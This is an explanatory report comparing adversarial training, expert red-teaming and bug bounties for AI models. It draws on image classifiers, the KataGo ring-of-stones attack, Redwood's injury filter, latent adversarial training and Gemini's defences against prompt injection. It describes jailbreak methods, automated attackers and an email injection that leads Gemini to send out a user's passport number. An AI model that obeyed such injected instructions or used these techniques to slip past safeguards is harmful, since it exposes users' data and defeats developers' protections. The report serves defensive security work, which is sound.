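# Adversarial training, expert red-teaming and bug bounties for AI models compared

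## The three methods and how they can be compared

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse some requests and add further safeguards around them to prevent misuse. Developers look for and repair weaknesses in these protections in three main ways. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it resists them. In expert red-teaming, an employer or client pays selected people for the time they spend testing attacks, whether or not they succeed. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying vulnerability they report.

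In this report, a vulnerability is a repeatable way to make an AI model or its safeguards fail at something they should do or prevent. The kind that gets the most attention is the jailbreak, an input or procedure that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one or a few blocked tasks, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most or all of a class of them, such as questions about building a biological weapon. AI agents, which browse the web or handle email for a user, have their own weakness, called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over the agent's actions by hiding instructions in material it reads.

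In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that must never help anyone forge a prescription. The chatbot refuses direct requests, but when a user asks for a scene in a stage play whose hero forges one, about three times in ten it writes the scene with details that would work at a real pharmacy. The play request is a task-specific jailbreak, and the pharmacy wants to stop it from working.

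### Why a model's weakness differs from a software bug

A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines and rewrite them. This worked for SQL injection, an attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to write queries that keep the site's commands separate from the visitor's text, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). David C explains this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

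Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, is an exception to this contrast because it has no general patch either. The industry manages it by blocking known exploits and making attacks harder. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) discuss Spectre in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, but they think such weaknesses are much more common in AI. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and it is often hard to tell why a particular failure happened.

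So the pharmacy's engineers have no line of code to correct. They can show the model many requests for plays about forgery, each paired with a refusal, and train it until it stops writing the scene. But they have to test whether it will also refuse the same request as a film script or a translation exercise. David C warns in particular against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful, writing in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different weaknesses, so developers have to measure how widely each repair works.

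Failures are also a matter of probability. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their testing at Microsoft, point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that getting one harmful reply doesn't tell testers how often the same prompt, or a similar one, will produce another. Suppose a repair cuts the pharmacy's problem from 30 successes in 100 tries to one. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them still has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous because it can mean the share of attempts that succeed, which is 1% here, or the share of targeted tasks on which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, which may be far higher.

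There is some dispute over which failures count as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven vendors that exclude reports of expected model behaviour and eight that reject reports without demonstrable impact. Under the first kind of policy, a pharmacy could reject a report that its chatbot wrote a play on request, because chatbots are expected to do that.

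### Who attacks, and what they hand over

Red-teaming has military roots. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Computer security took up the practice, and AI developers followed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how a campaign with outside experts runs:

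1. OpenAI's staff decide which dangers to test for and choose people with matching knowledge.
2. They settle which version of the model the testers will get, sometimes an early one without its safeguards.
3. They supply an interface and instructions, loose ones if the aim is to discover new risks.
4. The testers hand over records of their prompts and the model's replies, with the type of harm and a rating of how serious it is.
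5. OpenAI works out whether the behaviour breaks its existing rules, and what to change.

The pharmacy might hire two practised jailbreakers for a fortnight, along with a pharmacist to judge whether the forgery in the scene would fool anyone. All three get the same fee even if they find nothing, so they can spend days on a difficult attack that may fail. The time allowed still matters. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time kept to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, while handpicked specialists, who had fewer limits, explored risks in more detail.

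Bug bounties come from the software industry. An unpaid system is older than the AI versions by decades: since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has taken in reports of software flaws and brokered repairs among the companies affected. Katie Moussouris later built Microsoft's first bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic now run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the route. A researcher applies, signs a confidentiality agreement, attacks the model and submits what worked, and the company grades the submission against criteria the researcher has not seen. Money follows only if the finding qualifies. (Anthropic's separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model pays nothing, which makes it a disclosure programme and not a bounty.)

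If the pharmacy posts such an offer, a drama student may find the stage-play trick by chance and collect the reward. The pharmacy pays nothing to the two hundred other people whose attempts fail, but somebody still has to read what they send. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions to its own software bounty since December 2017, fewer than one in five. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute also warned about the cost of sorting submissions. The two agencies advised developers to define the scope clearly and to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to take part.

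Adversarial training started in machine-learning research, where people working on image classifiers mixed doctored pictures into the training data. Nobody needs to file a report, because the attacks themselves serve as training data. They usually come from automated red-teaming, a form of attack testing in which a program, often another AI model, generates and refines the attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer was a failure.

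At the pharmacy, an attacker model would write thousands of plays, letters and film treatments about forgery. Engineers would keep the ones that worked and train the chatbot to refuse them while still writing harmless drama. The attacker would then try again on the new version. Most of the money would go on engineers and computing time. The work is given to a machine because it requires so many attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post on an automated attacker of that name, argues that human exercises produce good examples of attacks, but too few and with too little variety to train a model on.

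### Finding, repairing and retesting

Red-teaming and bounties find weaknesses, but the model improves only if someone acts on the findings. At Microsoft, the red team's job is only to identify risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Adversarial training mainly repairs weaknesses, though its automated attacker has to find some first.

When the pharmacy receives the report about the stage play, it can make roughly four kinds of repair. Two of these are retraining the chatbot and retraining a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks dangerous exchanges. Either is adversarial training if the training data consists of attacks, wherever the attacks came from.

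Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company responded after researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. These blocked harmless requests are called false positives, and most classifier repairs risk producing some. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how often the classifier blocks other kinds of attack.

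The pharmacy could also leave the AI unchanged and alter the product around it, for instance by switching off creative writing, which its customers would probably not need. For agents, David C favours limiting what the system can do, so that a model reading an email from a stranger has no more privileges than the stranger. Such repairs can be quick. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that relied partly on conventional security flaws, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

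Lastly, a company can restrict access so that only people with a good reason can reach the risky behaviour. Anthropic has done this with some models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, manually vetting each user's legitimacy and security practices. The pharmacy might let its own staff use a version that discusses forged prescriptions in detail, since they have to spot forgeries.

After the repair, the engineers run the original attack again many times, then reworded versions, then a batch of harmless requests to see whether the repair has broken anything. Experts' findings can also be reused in later tests. Red-teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in areas such as images that lend themselves to misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues recount that OpenAI took the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more like them, which produced an automatic test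 that it could repeat cheaply. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the whole loop of testing and repair a break-fix cycle. Microsoft went through it several times with its Phi-3 models, and the team warns that a repair can introduce new risks.

In practice, findings from one method are used in another. OpenAI released a security update for its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in December 2025 after an automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. The same process can use techniques from real attackers, and it could also use bounty reports.

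Which method is better therefore depends on the budget and the stage of development. If the pharmacy already has thirty reports of problems it hasn't fixed, paying for another is a poor use of money. If it has just retrained the chatbot and every known attack fails, more training on those attacks will probably do little, and new attackers would be much more useful. Timing matters as much. Selected experts can test an early version months before release. Testing the live product shows what users face, including safeguards and monitoring, but by then users are already exposed to any problems. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot fix the copies people have downloaded, so finding a vulnerability after release is much less useful for defence.

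### Measuring cost, coverage and adaptivity

The comparison counts the money, staff hours and computing time each method uses. For a method that finds weaknesses, the natural measure is resources used per distinct, confirmed vulnerability, including the hours spent on worthless reports. For a repair, it is resources used per reduction in attack success rate. The comparison must also count a repair's false positives and any loss of ability, because a chatbot can become very hard to jailbreak by refusing harmless requests too.

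Coverage is the share of the important vulnerabilities that a method finds or removes. Nobody has a full list of them, but comparing the findings of two teams that work separately gives an estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 vulnerabilities in the pharmacy's chatbot, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's vulnerabilities, which suggests that its 15 are about a quarter of the total, or about 60 in all. Together the teams have found 30, so their coverage is about one half. This method tends to overestimate coverage because both teams are likely to find the easy vulnerabilities, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. For repairs, coverage is measured by how much the success rate falls on attacks that were not used in the training.

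A comparison should also account for severity, since one universal jailbreak matters more than ten trivial ones. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A comparison of methods could weight its counts with a similar scale.

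Adaptivity is how quickly and how well a method finds or stops new kinds of attack. Speed includes both the time from when an attack becomes possible until the developer learns of it, and the time from then until a repair is live. If the pharmacy adds voice calls in March and some trick of speech gets past the safeguards, training on written plays may do nothing against it. The next red-team contract might begin in September. A bounty hunter could try the trick the evening voice calls launch, if the bounty covers voice, but the pharmacy would still have to build the repair.

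Measuring how well a defence works requires a harder test than replaying old attacks. A defence that stops every attack on last year's list may still fail against an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. The pharmacy should give its next testers a full description of the stage-play repair before they start, and count how many tries they need to get round it.

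## Adversarial training in image classifiers and Go programs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Early forms of adversarial training used such pictures, but nobody could say exactly which attacks they would stop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training a precise goal:

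min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ, which may alter each colour value by at most ε. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker searches for the change that raises the loss most on one image. In the outer part, training searches for the weights that minimise the average (E) of this worst loss over all images. If the result is close to zero, no change within the limit will fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses. There is no such guarantee for changes outside the limit.

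### A small example, and the search that real networks need

Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat has the inputs 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, so its score is 0.20 − 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.12, and the classifier correctly answers "cat". An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The score falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.16, to −0.04, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

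The attack works because many small changes to an image add up. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear score had weights with an average size of 0.01, changing every number by 8/255 of its range (the usual limit in tests) could move the score by almost 1.

Adversarial training would now adjust the weights using the attacked inputs 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, still labelled "cat". A simple rule adds a tenth of each input to its weight, giving new weights of 0.53, −0.21 and 0.81. The original picture then scores 0.206. The worst allowed change lowers that score by 0.155, but the classifier still answers "cat".

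In a linear model the attacker can read the worst change straight off the weights. In a neural network the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker has to search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which treats each training image as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each colour value rose slightly. This is the gradient.
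3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, the search took seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. The outer update then treats the attacked image as an ordinary training example and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that image. The next search runs against the new weights. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst point is a good direction for the whole problem. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice.

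The search could still miss a change that raises the loss further. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained against this search would resist any other attack that relies on gradients.

Training on single-step attacks takes much less computation, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with perturbations limited to 12/255. The network correctly classified 80% of clean images but 0% of images under a stronger attack. Adversarial training can produce a model that resists only the kind of attack it was trained on, and the Go programs failed in the same way.

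### Nine years of results on images

On handwritten digits, the 2017 method produced a network that correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, but they thought secure networks were within reach and invited others to attack theirs.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table listed an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. The 2017 method scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and the best model scored 93.68% and 73.71%. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 8/255 therefore still succeeds against the best model on about a quarter of the images. With a hundred classes instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack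 on RobustBench is 42.66%.

Even these figures can overstate a defence's robustness, because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the model it is testing. MeanSparse reached 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it reduced that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks they had built on a related model.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model on 300 million synthetic images. They estimated that with more data and larger networks, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, but that getting there would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, against somewhat over 10^21 for their own model. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer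 matched their labels. The sensible target is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, and the best model is still about 16 points short of 90%.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of them correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training requires the boundary between two classes to lie some distance from every training image, so the boundary needs a more complicated shape. Networks too small to represent such a boundary ended up assigning every image to the same class.

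*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 robust models. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, they lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on its hundred-class version and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These figures are for attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount. The size of the loss depends heavily on which models are compared. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points behind the undefended model on the same leaderboard, but it is a much larger network with far more training data. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% right, and the robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

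### Kinds of change that were not in the training

A limit on each colour value is only one way to define a small change. An attacker could also limit the total size of the change and concentrate it on a few pixels, or warp the picture slightly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of such alternatives for ImageNet and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on.

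*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) shows how much the protection can vary between attacks. One model, trained against changes of limited total size, kept 84% accuracy under that attack, but only 8% when the limit applied to each colour value and 5% under warping. Training on a limit for each colour value carried over better. That model scored 58% on its own attack, 82% on changes of limited total size and 43% on warping. But a real attacker can choose whichever attack works, and the model classified only 13% of images correctly under all twelve attacks tested.

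Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They looked at all the images that a network confidently labels "cat", including many that look like noise to people, and measured how many independent directions this set extends in. The number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class, depending on the measure. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then every picture of a dog lies close to some part of it. Across 18 networks, the regions of the more robust ones extended in fewer directions, but still in far more than the real photographs did. This correlation doesn't prove that the size of the region causes the weakness, but if it does, that would explain why training against one kind of change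 leaves so many others open.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

The board game Go avoids two problems that might explain these failures in image classifiers. The classifiers may not be good enough yet, and the tests may include images that people also get wrong. In Go, the best programs play far better than any human, the rules limit an attacker to a few hundred legal moves, and the programs learn by playing an opponent that is trying to win.

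Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This attacker could query a copy of KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead.

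The researchers stopped this attack with a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and the rule made KataGo only slightly weaker. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group inside the ring first.

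This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo when the program examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", before each move, a setting at which it plays much better than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72%. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer.

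KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their program found it. This is evidence for automated search, but only weak evidence against bounties, because nobody had offered these users a reward or asked them to look for weaknesses. Once people knew about the attack, online players found new versions of the ring, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, added them to the program's training.

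### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began defending KataGo by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with the ring already forming. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 test games at 32 visits against a version from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the defended program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

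In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of this defence and tried two more. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. The second was based on Wu's suggestion that KataGo might misjudge large groups because its convolutional network builds up information about the board from small patches. To test this, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on small patches in this way.

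The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each defence. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 processor. Each attacker's GPU-day total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training in GPU-days (share of defender's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 (10%) |
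| Hand-written positions, to May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 (13%) |
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 1,865 (6%) |
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 (13%) |
| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 (9%) |
| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 (9%) |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 (26%) |
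| Nine rounds of iterated training | Fresh cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 1,401 (5%) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 (467%) |

The "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repeating the board then stop it from recapturing. This was a new kind of attack, as all the other successful attackers in the table used some form of ring.

In each round of iterated training, KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, but attackers beat it again by slightly changing the ring. The defence did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's play. At equal search, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from.

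The attacker's share looks so large because the vision transformer was a much weaker program, trained for only 563 GPU-days. About 2,200 of the attacker's GPU-days went into training the original cyclic attacker, and adapting it took only about 400 more. Without adaptation, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits against a design it had never played, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) with a hybrid of the two designs, which handled ring positions better but remained vulnerable.

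Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The later results give this limited support at best. The May 2024 version had received well over twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 version, yet the new attacker did better against it. But ring positions were always a tiny part of KataGo's training and resembled one another, so training on a large and varied collection of attacks might still work. Tseng and colleagues think it could, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute.

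### How far the Go results apply to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that if nobody can make a vastly superhuman program robust in a small, closed game, open-ended applications will probably be harder still. Part of this argument applies well to chatbots. KataGo shows that great skill can coexist with gross errors, and that a model can train on many examples of an attack and still fail on a variation that a beginner could handle. A chatbot's attacker also has more freedom than KataGo's, because a user can type anything, without a limit like ε or rules of play. Salvatore and colleagues similarly warn, based on work with images, that good behaviour across all possible text and images may be harder to achieve than robust vision, which is itself unsolved.

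The argument is weaker if the cause lies in how Go programs learn. With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots. Language models first learn from text written by many people, and may already have the concepts they need to recognise an old attack in new words. If so, a few examples could help them more than they helped KataGo. The Go experiments can't settle this, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

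A chatbot's developer also has defences that KataGo lacked. A Go program must make a move in every position, while a chatbot can refuse, or a safety classifier can block the exchange at the risk of a false positive. The Go attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for such practice, suspend accounts and update the model. These measures help less once an attack is simple enough for people to pass on, as the cyclic attack was.

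An attacker that wins only 4% of its games against KataGo has failed. A jailbreaker with the same success rate can keep trying until one attempt works, so chatbot defences need to hold attackers to a much lower success rate than any of the Go defences did at high search.

The main obstacle to collecting more attacks was the effort of finding them. In the nine rounds of iterated training, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing on the attackers as on the defence. They suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, such as disturbing a model's internal states directly instead of searching for a complete sequence of moves.

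## Training language models against attacks

The final score of a Go game shows whether an attack worked, but most harms in language have no such clear test. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore paid people both to attack a language model's output filter and to judge the results. The team, at the nonprofit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a filter that would catch every harmful output.

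### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood's system took three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which had to continue the plot without anyone getting hurt. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier scored the chance that each contained an injury and blocked those with high scores. The researchers used missed injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic errors, which a system must not make even once.

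The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled extracts based on fan fiction, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand, trying to describe an injury while keeping the classifier's score below 5%, which added 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, which added 12,514 more. For the last round, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up possible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Contractors produced 4,904 examples with this tool. Many attacks were borderline, and labellers found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones.

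Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure unaided and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards, they took 44 minutes unaided and 26 with the tool. Redwood estimated that a failure found in 13 minutes cost about $8, so the training raised the cost to roughly $16. This is a real improvement, but it would stop hardly anyone who wanted to break the filter.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new extracts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of them. The researchers achieved this low rate with a very strict cut-off, which blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly mattered in the story task, because the system could keep proposing sentences until one passed, and raters liked the filtered stories about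 as much as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

Redwood's researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a story that the classifier wrongly passed. In it, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

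The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which encouraged ambiguous cases, so the training data contained few blatant injuries. It had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. The classifier was also small and had barely learned from the examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples, though most of them contained injuries. The team concluded that robustness is hard to achieve, but thought the project gave little evidence of what better execution could achieve.

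### Attacking internal states instead of text

Redwood needed people partly because adversarial text is hard to search for automatically. An image attacker can follow the gradient by changing colour values slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the loss, but the new numbers almost never correspond to a real token. An attacker who needs real text has to try one substitution after another and run the model each time.

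Latent adversarial training avoids this search by leaving the text alone and changing the numbers inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. These numbers can change by any amount, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent, as with images. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give an objective that simplifies to:

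min over θ of E [ L(h) + λ × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ) ]

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, δ is the attacker's change to it, and ε limits the size of that change. As before, θ is the weights and L is the loss. The first term keeps the model accurate when nobody is attacking. The second term is the min-max objective from image classifiers, applied inside the network, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

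A chatbot should refuse harmful requests. In the most common version of the method, the attacker looks for a change to the hidden state that makes the model likely to give a specific harmful answer, written in advance. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change. Another version uses less compute because it needs no search. It takes the average hidden state for harmless requests, subtracts the average for harmful ones, and adds the difference to the hidden state of a harmful request. The model then tends to treat the request as harmless and comply.

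Even without a search through text, the attack takes up most of the computing. A typical search of eight steps accounts for about two-thirds of it, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. They reduced the total computing per training step by 29.6%, partly by running the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from some of its components, but this made the model moderately less robust. They also found that protecting only the last token of a prompt is not enough, because the model's later layers combine information from all the tokens, so the attack can still take effect through the unprotected ones.

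Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared latent adversarial training with their own defence, which adjusts hidden states while the model is running. They tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against a range of published jailbreaks, and measured the models' knowledge, fluency and ability to follow instructions. On three models, latent adversarial training made the model safer than their method did at any setting. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training left the model markedly less useful. Developers can also adjust the strength of the hidden-state defence after training, while latent adversarial training fixes the balance between safety and usefulness in the weights. The comparison isn't quite even, because latent adversarial training had about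 twice as much training data.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that the method covers too few kinds of harmful behaviour. Real jailbreaks get models to misbehave in many ways, such as in role-play, in computer code or in another language. An attacker that aims for one prewritten answer, or always adds the same difference, mostly produces direct compliance, so the model learns to resist little else.

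Chen and colleagues' solution is to search for several changes at once. They apply each change at an early layer and measure the average shift it causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is large when the shifts are both strong and different from one another. For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is √2 (about 1.41) if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The researchers tested the resulting models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on seven kinds of jailbreak and report substantially better robustness than earlier versions of latent adversarial training achieved, without excessive refusals.

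Someone typing into a chat window can't edit hidden states directly. Some changes used in training may not correspond to any possible text, and training against those is wasted effort. Some texts may also produce changes larger than ε. Resistance to changes in hidden states is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model resists jailbreaks, and tests with real jailbreak prompts matter more.

### Gemini and instructions hidden in email

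Google DeepMind searched for real text when it trained its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe a typical case. A user mentions a passport number in a conversation and later asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. That email is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or what else the user has said, so the same email has to work in many conversations. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls the function that sends the number out.

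The company built several automated attackers. One, called TAP, uses a language model to write many versions of the injected text and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the function call the attacker wants. Another, Actor-Critic, uses one model to write attacks and a second to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

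To build the training set, the team generated conversations with a wide range of tools and fictional private data. It then inserted attacks that had worked and used another program to turn them into thousands of variations. To get good responses for the model to imitate, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept only the responses in which Gemini ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added adversarial training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an answer to imitate.

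Shi and colleagues then ran the attackers again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself. They had left the calendar function out of the adversarial training to see whether the resistance would carry over to it. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attacker's best text obtained the passport number.

| Function the attacker exploits | Attacker | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained |
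|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in the training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in the training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
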